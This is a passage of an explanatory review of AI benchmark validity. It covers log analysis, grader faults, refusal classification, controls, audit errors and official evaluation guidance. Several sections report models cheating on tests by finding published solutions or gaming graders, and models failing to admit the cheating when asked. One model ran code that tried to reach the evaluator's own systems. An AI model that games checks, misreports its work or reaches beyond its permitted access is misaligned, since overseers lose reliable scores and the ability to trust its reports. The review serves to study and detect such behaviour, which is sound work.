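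The weak point in Freiesleben's proposal is that the theory comes from research on people. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. But the pattern found in people may not apply to language models. If it doesn't, researchers who kept revising their tests until the pattern appeared would be hiding a real difference. Kearns's results give some reason for caution, since the number of parameters in a model affects its scores on most tasks and has no obvious human equivalent.

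How much theory a benchmark needs depends on the claim. If a company says its model fills in a particular tax form correctly 98% of the time, a large sample of those forms is enough to check the claim. If the company says the model is good at reasoning, customers may rely on it for tasks it hasn't been tested on, such as contracts or medical advice, so the company needs evidence that success on its benchmark correlates with success on such tasks.

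## Diagnostic checks on the test run and on the audit itself

A benchmark with good questions and a correct answer key can still give an inaccurate score if something goes wrong during the test. These faults don't show in the total, which counts each attempt only as right or wrong. To find them, an evaluator has to read the log, also called a transcript, which records the instructions, the model's output, the tools it used and the grader's marks.

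| What happened | How the total counts it | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The grader could not read a right answer | Wrong | The right answer in an unexpected form |
| The model refused | Wrong | An open refusal, or an excuse for stopping |
| A server failed or cut the model off | Wrong | An error message or an unfinished reply |
| The model passed without doing the task | Right | A shortcut |

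Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. Reviewers find in the logs that 6 of the passes were shortcuts, and that the 40 failures include 5 right answers the grader could not read, 8 refusals and 4 server failures. The model actually solved 59 tasks, so the original total is close only because the errors nearly cancel out. A customer would leave out the server failures and get 61% (59 of 96). A security agency that wants to know what the model could do without its safeguards would also leave out the refusals and get 67% (59 of 88).

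### Right answers and refusals marked wrong

Many graders use a parser, a short program that extracts the final answer from a longer reply. The parser may look for a line that begins "Answer:" even though the question never asked for one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which unstated assumptions like this lowered measured performance by 5.3%. If the instructions do state the format, the paper counts a failure to follow it as a genuine error.

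When answers the parser can't read count as wrong, the score is the share of readable answers multiplied by the accuracy on those answers. A model with 80% accuracy and 90% readable answers scores 72%. A model with 76% accuracy and 98% readable answers scores 74.5%, so it wrongly ranks higher. Reporting the readable share next to the score would expose the problem.

Other grading bugs can lower scores by as much. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a scoring bug that underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks, and an overly strict rule for numerical answers that underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% on another.

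Refusals are harder to count than unread answers because models express them in many ways. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by researchers from the UK's AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other organisations. Models had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. In some logs, a model called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others.

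The team then had a language model read each log in full and classify it as no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so), or a complete refusal. They compared its labels with human labels on 400 samples. The model chose the right category 99.0% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases it flags, was 0.998 out of 1.

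That result is less conclusive than it looks, partly because a single researcher supplied the labels. Reviewing them revealed a behaviour that the categories had not covered, in which a model gives up and claims that the puzzle has no solution. The team added this to the definition of indirect refusal and tested the revised definition on the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues advise testing on logs not used to refine the definition. The new definition is also debatable, since a model that calls a solvable puzzle unsolvable may have made a mistake rather than refused.

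### Faulty servers and changing websites

Evaluators usually reach a model, and often its tools, through someone else's servers, so requests may fail, exceed a usage limit or time out. WebArena tests how well agents (models that use tools in a loop to work towards a goal) can use websites. Limits on how often the agents could contact the sites stopped them from completing tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the test software detect such interruptions and stop the run, so that nobody mistakes an interruption for a wrong answer.

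Websites also change after a benchmark's release. In the web-browser section of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, site changes had broken 13 of 46 tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. If agents suddenly start failing tasks they used to pass, that is a good reason to check the site before blaming the model.

A server can also work badly without producing an error. A company may serve a compressed copy of a model that is cheaper to run but slightly less accurate, and the logs would look normal. An evaluator can detect this by repeating questions on which the full model's accuracy is already known throughout the run and checking for a drop in accuracy.

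### When half the tasks are faulty

Kirgis and colleagues used logs to re-examine τ-bench Airline, in which an agent has to help a simulated customer, update bookings and follow the airline's policy. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. The expected actions conflicted with the policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading had errors in eight. When they excluded the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that an agent passed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 agents.

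Removing the faulty tasks halved the number of tasks but hardly changed the number passed, which went from 10.4 (20.8% of 50) to 10 (40.0% of 25). The score nearly doubled because the agents had almost never passed the faulty tasks reliably.

The corrected score may be too high, because the search looked for faults that lowered agents' scores. The LLM judges that read the logs had instructions to stop if the run had passed. Zhu and colleagues had already found a fault that raised scores in the same benchmark. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and an agent passes if the bookings stay as they were. An agent that returned only empty replies passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, which was higher than an agent based on GPT-4o and close to the corrected average of 40.0%.

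People also disagreed about which tasks were faulty. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues judged faulty, but also 9 others. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 and 12 others. These models are useful for finding tasks that may be faulty, but an evaluator who dropped every task they flagged would discard good ones.

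Reading the logs can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on τ-bench Airline, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the policy when a customer kept pushing for an exception.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent with tools can sometimes get full marks by finding a published solution or exploiting a weakness in the grader. In a 2025 account for CAISI, part of NIST, Hamin and Edelman call this cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. Their definition concerns the validity of the score and doesn't require intent to deceive.

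Solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that improperly reveals the answer, is distinct from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic marking without doing the intended task. Contamination during a test can affect even a model trained before the benchmark existed. NIST describes a case in which blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

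CAISI searched its old logs for cheating. Several language models read each log, along with the task's intended solution, and rated their confidence, from 1 to 10, that cheating had occurred. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people verified every case in which the cheating succeeded.

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Logs with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
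| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known security flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, because human review removes false alarms but does not recover missed cases. If the search found 80% of the successful cheating on CVE-Bench, for example, the true rate would be 6%. The rates depend on the tasks as well as the models, since several models exploited the same few loopholes. CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Evaluators should count the two separately, because a failed attempt may be worrying but does not inflate the score.

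Newer models can cause much larger problems. METR (2026), a group that tests AI agents, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

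| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR instead relied on the general trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An evaluator in this position could close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

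Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute for reading the logs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. When asked afterwards, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Cheating rates did not rise or fall consistently with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal.

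Benchmark designers can block some shortcuts in advance. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published scientific models. A separate program calculates the final score on data that the agent cannot reach. Another agent, which the researchers had checked against human judgement, reads every log for signs of gaming. Kirgis and colleagues argue that log review will remain necessary even with careful design, because nobody can foresee every shortcut.

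### Positive and negative controls

One objection to automated log review is that a language model that checks logs must itself be checked, and so must the person or program that checks it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is easier than carrying out a long task. That is plausible, but the false alarms on τ-bench show that the reviewing model can still make mistakes.

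Controls can end this regress because the evaluator knows the right result in advance. A positive control contains a known effect that the check must find, while a negative control is a case where the check must find nothing.

| What the evaluator is checking | Positive control | Negative control |
|---|---|---|
| A task and its grader | A known correct solution must pass | An agent that does nothing must fail |
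| A cheating detector | It must flag known cases of cheating | It must not flag honest work |
| A paired-edit test | It must detect an edit that has to change the answer | It must not report an effect from a meaningless edit |

The empty replies on τ-bench were a negative control, and the benchmark failed it. Impossible tasks are another such control, because any pass must come from cheating or a faulty grader. NIST mentions a study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases.

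AISI once misconfigured a hacking test, which made the task impossible. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. In a total score, this run would have counted only as a failed task.

As a positive control, Zhu and colleagues recommend a program that solves each task automatically from a known solution. If the program fails, the task or the grader is broken. In trial runs on CVE-Bench, they noticed that agents consistently passed one type of attack, and traced this to a shortcut. Correcting the faults they found there reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

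A positive control is informative only if it is about as hard to detect as the cases that matter. AISI tested its cheating detector on examples that people had already identified to estimate how many cases it missed. The detector may miss a larger share of the cases that people find hard to spot.

### An audit that audited itself

The programs that run paired edits need controls too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) set out to check five safety benchmarks by editing the questions, and found serious errors in their own software. They tested two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on each benchmark, for a total of ten combinations.

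| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Whether a model repeats common misconceptions |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers to questions |
| ToxiGen | Recognition of hateful text |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences |
| XSTest | Refusal of harmless requests |

Each item received target edits and two kinds of baseline or surface edit: format edits and paraphrases. For each of the three, the researchers averaged the size of the change in score over 200 items, ignoring its direction. With T for the target edits, F for the format edits and P for the paraphrases, they calculated

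ratio = T / max(F, P, 0.01)

A ratio above 1 means target edits changed the scores more than either kind of surface edit. The 0.01 prevents division by zero when surface edits have no effect.

In one failure, some edits meant to change how the answer options were labelled never reached the scorer. The researchers fixed the program that displayed the questions, but the scorer built its own version of each question in a separate file, which still ignored the change. In the displayed version, only 0.2% of the format edits left the text unchanged on TruthfulQA and 1.8% on BBQ. In the scorer's version, all of them left the text unchanged on both benchmarks.

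Suppose target edits change the score by 0.5 on average and surface edits change it by 0.1, a ratio of 5. If the surface edits are never applied, their effect is 0, the denominator is set to its floor of 0.01, and the ratio rises to 50. The fault makes the result look better and can't be detected from the ratio alone.

Another failure came from a parser that could read only 44% of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA. The program marked the other 56% wrong, so the model could not have scored more than 44%. Format edits changed how Qwen phrased its answers, and therefore how many the parser could read. If an edit raised the readable share from 44% to 60%, the score of a model that got half of the readable answers right would rise from 22% to 30%, even though the model had not improved. The researchers replaced the parser with a method that compares the probabilities the model gives to the options.

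A third failure was in the ratio itself. On most of these benchmarks, a target edit is supposed to change the answer. On BBQ, however, the target edit swaps one social group for another, and a fair model should give the same answer. Its T and ratio would both be 0, which looks like the worst possible result. Qwen did get a ratio of 0, but it answered only 34.0% of the original three-option questions correctly, about what guessing would give. The ratio doesn't show whether Qwen treated the groups equally or didn't understand the questions.

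The remaining failures included a method of calculating error margins that separated the original items from their edited versions, and several scoring faults. On CrowS-Pairs, the program treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the right answer, so Mistral's score of 0.99 wrongly suggested excellent fairness. On ToxiGen, the researchers introduced a new bug while fixing an old one. The scorer searched the model's 50 most probable next tokens for its verdict, usually found neither possible answer, and defaulted to the more common label, which made F and P exactly 0. The researchers noticed this bug only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

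After the repairs, seven of the ten verdicts changed.

### What the ratio can still miss

Even after the repairs, the ratio ignores whether a score rises or falls. Suppose a target edit reverses the right answer and the grader updates its key. Triage model B always picks the longer option, so its answers stay the same and its score changes on every item, which makes T equal to 1. Paraphrasing the patient's description doesn't change B's answers, so its ratio is 1/0.01 = 100, the maximum. A model that got both versions of every item right would have a ratio of 0.

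This may be relevant to the results on TruthfulQA, where T was exactly 1.000 for both models and every item's score changed. The models had answered only 48.5% and 52.0% of the original items correctly, and a model that understood the edits would be unlikely to turn every wrong answer into a right one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an undetected scoring fault could produce a large T, and that evaluators would have to check the direction of the changes before treating a large T as sensitivity to the target.

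Dividing by a small number also exaggerates differences. Mistral's T was nearly the same on XSTest (0.990) and TruthfulQA (1.000), but its ratio was about 85 on XSTest and 8.3 on TruthfulQA, because the larger of its surface effects was 0.012 on XSTest and 0.120 on TruthfulQA. Subtracting that effect from T instead of dividing by it would give 0.98 and 0.88.

As a negative control, the researchers replaced the target edits with placebo edits and compared the two ratios. The real ratio was at least four times the placebo ratio in four of the eight cases with a ratio above zero. All four were on XSTest or ToxiGen.

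### The six-point gate

Li and colleagues propose that an audit should withhold its verdict until it passes six checks.

| Check | Requirement | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Edits and answers get through | Fewer than 20% of edits leave the scored text unchanged, and any parser reads at least 95% of answers | Partly in place |
| Better than guessing | The original score is at least two standard errors above a trivial baseline | In place |
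| Usable ratio | The larger surface effect is at least 0.02 | In place |
| Paired error margins | Each item stays with its edited versions in the calculation | In place |
| Expected behaviour | The report states whether target edits should change the answer | Proposed |
| Safe repairs | Every fix to the scoring comes with an inspection of the output and a test for that bug | Proposed |

A result counts as confirmatory only if all six checks are in place and it passes them. The last two checks were still proposals, so none of the ten cases could have qualified, regardless of its results. The researchers call this a procedural fact, not a finding about the benchmarks.

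| Outcome | Cases | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | CrowS-Pairs (both models), BBQ (Mistral) | Edits did not reach the scored text, or the ratio did not suit the test |
| Grader not validated | ToxiGen (both models), XSTest (Qwen) | Nobody had compared the grader with human labels |
| Failed a numerical check | BBQ (Qwen), XSTest (Mistral) | The original score was too close to guessing |
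| Exploratory | TruthfulQA (both models) | It passed the checks in place, but two were only proposals |
| Confirmatory | None | |

Separating these outcomes is useful because each calls for a different response. For example, an unvalidated grader needs human labels, while an unsuitable ratio needs replacing. The minimum surface effect is a weaker idea because it would reject a model that followed the target and ignored surface edits completely, which is the best possible behaviour. An audit that used differences instead of ratios would not need this rule. The thresholds are engineering choices. With 200 items and a score near 50%, two standard errors are about 0.07, far more than the 0.02 the gate requires.

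The study is small, with two models, 200 items per benchmark and one prompt template. The researchers preregistered their plan but classed the later analyses as exploratory after finding new bugs. They describe their five types of failure as a starting list and do not claim that other audits have the same faults at the same rate. Even so, several of the errors produced figures that looked fit to publish. The researchers recommend publishing a history of bugs with every audit, including what each wrong figure was, how someone found the fault and whether it arose during a repair.

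### Measurements inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal activity can fail in the same way, by returning a believable number instead of an error. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, a note by Reblitz-Richardson (September 2026), describes six such failures in research on how models refuse requests and make moral judgements.

One experiment tested whether refusal uses the same internal features as moral concepts. Researchers can represent a concept as a direction in the model's activations, typically the difference between its average activations on texts that involve the concept and on texts that don't. They then measure how much of one direction lies within the space formed by others, from 0 for none to 1 for all. A low value for refusal would suggest that the model represents it separately from moral concepts.

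The positive control showed that it would have been unsafe to conclude that refusal is not a moral direction, because the method failed to recognise known moral directions as moral. Each known direction was left out in turn when constructing the moral space, and should then have scored higher than random directions. At the point just before OLMo-3 begins its reply, the known directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, but they needed to score above 0.557 to exceed 95% of random directions.

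The cause was that activations at that point vary in few independent ways. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along each independent direction, the effective number of dimensions is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The effective number of dimensions equals the true number when the variation is evenly spread, and falls towards 1 when a single direction dominates. It was 14.7 at that point in OLMo-3. The moral space had three dimensions, so a typical random direction would score about √(3/14.7) = 0.45, almost the same as the known moral directions scored. Elsewhere in the text, the activations varied in many more directions.

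Another fault affected estimates of how much individual parts of the model contributed to its internal activity. On models with OLMo-3's design, a common calculation that skipped a scaling step gave about three times the true value. A check that only set a minimum for the estimated contributions would have missed this error. Reblitz-Richardson instead requires their total to match the measured activity, so an estimate can fail for being too high as well as too low.

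The note also recommends calculating in advance whether an experiment could detect the expected effect, and checking whether the measurement is taken before or after the layer at which the model's decision is fixed. Its evidence comes from one research programme and four open models, and each failure was established on only one or two of those models.

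## Turning the three kinds of check into requirements

Official guidance on testing language models covers graders and many diagnostic checks, but it covers much less about paired edits or whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Four recent documents deal with the subject. None is legally binding in itself, although European law gives one extra weight.

### What official guidance covers

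Two of the documents are drafts from NIST, the US standards agency. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on NIST AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. (A separate NIST report, by Keller and colleagues, covers the statistics.) In August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* invited comments on NIST AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of any AI system.

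In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside organisations that test models. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, which it still cites as an initial draft.

The EU's Code of Practice has the most legal force. The AI Act places duties on companies whose advanced models pose "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that these companies can show compliance by following the Code or by other methods, and that enforcement, which can include recalling a model, was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

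Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code commit to model evaluations whose results are accurate within the test (internal validity), are a fair guide to behaviour outside it (external validity), and are ones other researchers can reproduce. The chapter lists ways to show internal validity, such as controlling for confounding variables and keeping test data out of training, but only as examples, so a company could leave any of them out and argue that other evidence is enough. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that promote the same three qualities, also without legal force.

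Signatories must meet the standard in a full risk assessment, which they carry out at least before releasing a model. Between full assessments, they may run lighter tests, including automated ones, that do not have to meet the standard.

The table compares the four documents. The entries for NIST AI 800-2 rely partly on Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which researchers reviewed the draft practice by practice.

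| | NIST AI 800-2 draft | International Network | EU Code | NIST AI 200-2 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, but one way to meet binding duties | Voluntary |
| Confidence calibration | No advice on asking models for their confidence | Not covered | Not named | The organisation chooses its tests |
| Grader validation | Covers scoring settings | Compare LLM judges with human labels and check them for bias | Agreement between human markers is one example of evidence | The organisation chooses its tests |
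| Counterfactual tests | Discusses sensitivity to prompt wording | No target edits | Varying parts of the test is one example of evidence | The organisation chooses its tests |
| Diagnostic checks | Contamination, debugging, release of logs | Contamination, cheating, refusals, awareness of the test, faulty servers | Leaked test data, sample size and inspection of logs are examples of evidence | The organisation chooses its tests |

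The EU Code's definition of external validity uses "calibrated" to mean that test results are a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test. This meaning is unrelated to a model's confidence.

Part of the gap in the Network's guidance comes from its scope, which mostly covers tests of what a model can do and excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, including many tests for bias. The scope doesn't explain the missing advice on confidence, since an evaluator can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage in almost any test of ability.

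Evaluators often adjust their prompts until a model does well, then report its score on the same items. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and its guidance covers it in more detail. The Network suggests using 70–80% of the items to adjust prompts and keeping the rest for the final score. On a 100-item test, this could leave 25 items for scoring, and a score of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 16 points. The Network therefore treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and puts more weight on the number of items in each part.

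### Two comments on the NIST draft

The Princeton researchers want NIST to add a check of models' confidence to its recommended protocol. An evaluator would ask each model how likely it is that it succeeded and compare the answers with the results. They also want evaluators to repeat every task, because a model that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails a different 30% each time, since users can avoid giving it those tasks.

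A rule that limits calibration error without first requiring a check of the grader could penalise a well-calibrated model. Suppose an agent is right on 90 of 100 tasks and states 90% confidence each time. If the answer key is wrong for 10 of the tasks it got right, its measured accuracy falls to 80% and it looks overconfident by 10 points. The same problem occurred on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark with many faulty airline tasks. When the Princeton researchers left those tasks out, almost every agent looked better calibrated.

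Eighteen civil-society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), asked for something different. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a trial of the draft guidance in which language models recommended houses to potential buyers and evaluators looked for racial bias and steering. NFHA concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, because careful work later will not reveal discrimination if nobody decides to test for it.

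The letter requests tests for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that a model's output changes when only a person's race, sex or other protected characteristic changes in the input. An evaluator would test for this with paired edits and also need a paraphrase baseline, which the letter doesn't mention.

Disparate impact means that outcomes differ between groups even if the model never uses race directly. Paired edits can miss it. Suppose a model recommends worse-resourced areas to buyers who live in certain postcodes. Changing only a buyer's stated race would not change the recommendation, so the model would pass. But if most buyers from those postcodes are Black, the model would still steer Black buyers towards worse-resourced areas. The evaluator has to compare recommendations across a realistic population of buyers to find this.

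NFHA also reports that people who read the raw data found made-up content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. It adds that the company supplying an LLM judge may withdraw it, which would stop the evaluation from working. A replacement judge will probably have different error rates, so the evaluator would have to compare it with human labels again.

### Twelve measures for agents

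The Princeton comment draws on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the most developed attempt to combine several checks. The paper takes four qualities from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turns them into twelve measures for AI agents.

| Quality | Procedure | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Variation in success, in the types of action, in their order, and in time and cost |
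| Robustness | Make tools fail, change data formats, paraphrase the instructions | Accuracy kept after each kind of change |
| Predictability | Ask for the agent's confidence when it finishes | Calibration error, AUROC, Brier score |
| Safety | Have an LLM judge look for broken rules in the logs | Share of tasks with no violation, severity of the violations |

If an agent succeeds in a share s of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

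(2s − 1)²

and the evaluator averages this over all the tasks. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 60%. If one succeeds on the same 60% of tasks every time, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 60% chance on every task, its consistency over five runs will average about 0.23.

Robustness is accuracy after a change divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that causes catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks and none in the rest would have a safety score of 0.99.

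They tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing and other assistant work, and on 26 τ-bench tasks that an earlier audit had judged sound. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, and more on τ-bench than on GAIA. Most models performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many were still sensitive to paraphrased instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

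Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but their ability to separate successes from failures did not improve on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Under a requirement that covered only calibration, these results would have counted as progress.

The overall score has a more basic weakness, because all the robustness tests are baseline edits, which don't change what the agent ought to do. Triage model B, which always picks the longer option, would give the same answers in every run and after every paraphrase of the patient's story. Its Brier score is 0.16, so its overall score would be (1 + 1 + 0.84)/3, or about 0.95. Model A, which follows the symptoms, would also score about 0.95 if it were equally consistent and robust. An evaluator using these measures for a medical model would need to add target edits.

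The robustness ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. If a paraphrase turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same and the ratio is 1, although 20 outcomes have changed.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require minimum scores before letting an agent work unsupervised. They acknowledge that developers could then optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures. There may be an early sign of this in the results, since calibration and safety improved most and Rabanser and colleagues think developers have deliberately trained for both.

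The best reply to this objection is that some checks are hard for a model to pass unless it has the property they test. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, so training a model to do well on it usually makes its confidence more useful. Likewise, a model is unlikely to pass a large set of new, unpublished target edits unless its answers follow the evidence. But this holds only for the kinds of case in the test. A developer could improve a model's calibration on exam questions and leave it overconfident about drug doses. Evaluators would also have to keep writing new cases, which is expensive.

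### A certificate for advice with no right answer

Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers are right, but much of the advice people ask for has no answer key. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" for such cases. It covers choices between two options and shows how far a question can change before the model's recommendation changes. They use "warrant" to mean how widely a recommendation is supported.

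Suppose a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students. The certificate has four tiers of tests, and the first tier at which the model switches to the tablet determines the result.

| Tier | Test | Result if the preference changes |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Ask the same question ten more times | No Warrant |
| T1 | Swap the order of the options, or ask which is worse | No Warrant |
| T2 | Ask about a narrower group, such as engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
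| T3 | Ask about a broader or related group, such as high-school students | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tiers gets Strong Warrant. The categories help a person see what to find out next. With Conditional Warrant, for instance, she should find out what the student is studying before buying anything.

Asking which option is worse is a true target edit, because a model that still prefers the laptop has to change its answer to "tablet". Triage model B would fail here, since it would pick the longer option both times. The changes in T2 and T3 are different because nobody has decided whether the right answer for engineering students should differ, so a changed recommendation only shows where the advice stops applying and is not an error.

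No answer key exists for the certificate either, so Vardi and Sedoc collected several kinds of indirect evidence, in the tradition of Cronbach and Meehl.

- **Do the edits do what they should?** Eighteen people compared 24 edited questions with the originals. For 23 of them, most people put the edit in the intended tier.
- **Do experts' categories match?** Experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions, ten for each category. For five of six models, the certificates rose significantly with the experts' categories. The share of exact matches ranged from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 25% for guessing.
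- **Do people agree more when warrant is stronger?** On another 100 questions, each answered by about 21 people, the rank correlation between warrant and human agreement was positive for all seven models. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 and was significant for six.
- **Is warrant more than confidence?** The two correlated at 0.22 to 0.64. Adding warrant to stated confidence gave a significantly better prediction of human agreement for five of the seven models.

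One question was whether a musician should sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat one. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini stated 100% confidence, but each contradicted itself when asked the same question again. When asked whether Spanish or Russian was the more useful language to learn, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident in its choice, yet that choice passed every test.

These results reasonably support the lower tiers, but they support the top one less. T3 did not significantly improve predictions of human agreement for any model, possibly because few recommendations fell into the Basic category. Agreement is also a weak measure of good advice. Whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person is a factual question, yet people split almost evenly on it, while both Claude models got Strong Warrant.

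A single reversal fails a tier, so the result depends on how many tests the evaluator runs. If a model had a 3% chance of a stray reversal on each of the 14 or so tests in T0 and T1, about 35% of its recommendations would get No Warrant by accident. Running fewer tests would reduce these accidental failures but miss more real reversals.

The certificate's main weakness is that a model Vardi and Sedoc call "stubborn" could get Strong Warrant for everything because it never changes its answer. They advise organisations to try a model on varied questions first and see whether the categories vary. A more direct test would be to add a positive control, a context in which the other option is clearly better, such as one describing a student who needs only a light screen for reading and drawing. A model that still recommended the laptop would not be using the context.

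### What a minimum report would contain

Neither proposal covers everything a buyer or regulator would need to know about an evaluation. For example, both leave out contamination tests. The table sets out a minimum report, using triage model A as an example. The figures for grader errors, edits and contamination are newly invented, but consistent with A's earlier scores.

| Entry | What to report | Triage model A |
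|---|---|---|
| Target and use | The ability, and the decision that depends on the score | Recognising emergencies from symptoms, with a nurse checking low-confidence answers |
| Accuracy | The score and its margin of error | 80%, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 88% |
| Confidence | The signal, a calibration measure and a separation measure | Stated percentage, ECE 0, AUROC 0.69 |
| Grader errors | Error rates against trusted labels, for each model tested | Doctors solved 50 items again and found no errors in the key |
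| Target edits | How often the model is right on both versions | 68 of 100 pairs |
| Baseline edits | How often the answer changes after a paraphrase | 6 of 100 items |
| Diagnostic checks | Each result, with the smallest problem the check could find | Options only: 50%. Contamination: none found, in a test that could reliably detect only a leak of half the items |
| Withholding rule | Results that would rule out a conclusion, fixed in advance | No claim that A follows symptoms if it gets fewer than 60 pairs right, changes more than 10 answers after paraphrases, or scores above 60% on the options alone |

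Even with no errors found in 50 items, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. A's calibration error of 0 is also imprecise, because only 40 answers had a stated confidence of 65%, and the accuracy measured on those has a margin of error of about 15 points. The contamination test is almost useless with so few items. A's score of 78% on the edited version is better evidence against memorisation, provided the testers had not published that version.

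Evaluators have to set the rule before they see the results because they can usually find a reason to excuse a bad result. Li and colleagues' six-point gate for audits works similarly. A rule can also limit a claim without blocking it. If A had failed only the options-only check, the hospital could still report A's score, but not as evidence of medical judgement.

### Who would pay, and who would set the limits?

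The most immediate objection to making such a report mandatory is its cost. Computing is a small part of that for a short test, since model A would need only 400 answers for one run of all four versions (original, edited, paraphrased and options only). Expert time costs more. If a doctor needed ten minutes for each of the 100 target edits, 100 paraphrases and 50 repeated items, the work would take about 42 hours. Repeated checks can also become expensive in daily use, since a reliance certificate takes about 31 queries for one recommendation, plus the work of writing the edits.

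The Network accepts that small evaluators must set priorities, but does not say which checks should come first. Evaluators could reasonably start with checks that reuse existing items, such as asking for confidence, hiding the question and reading a sample of logs. They could then add target edits for any use where a wrong answer might cause serious harm.

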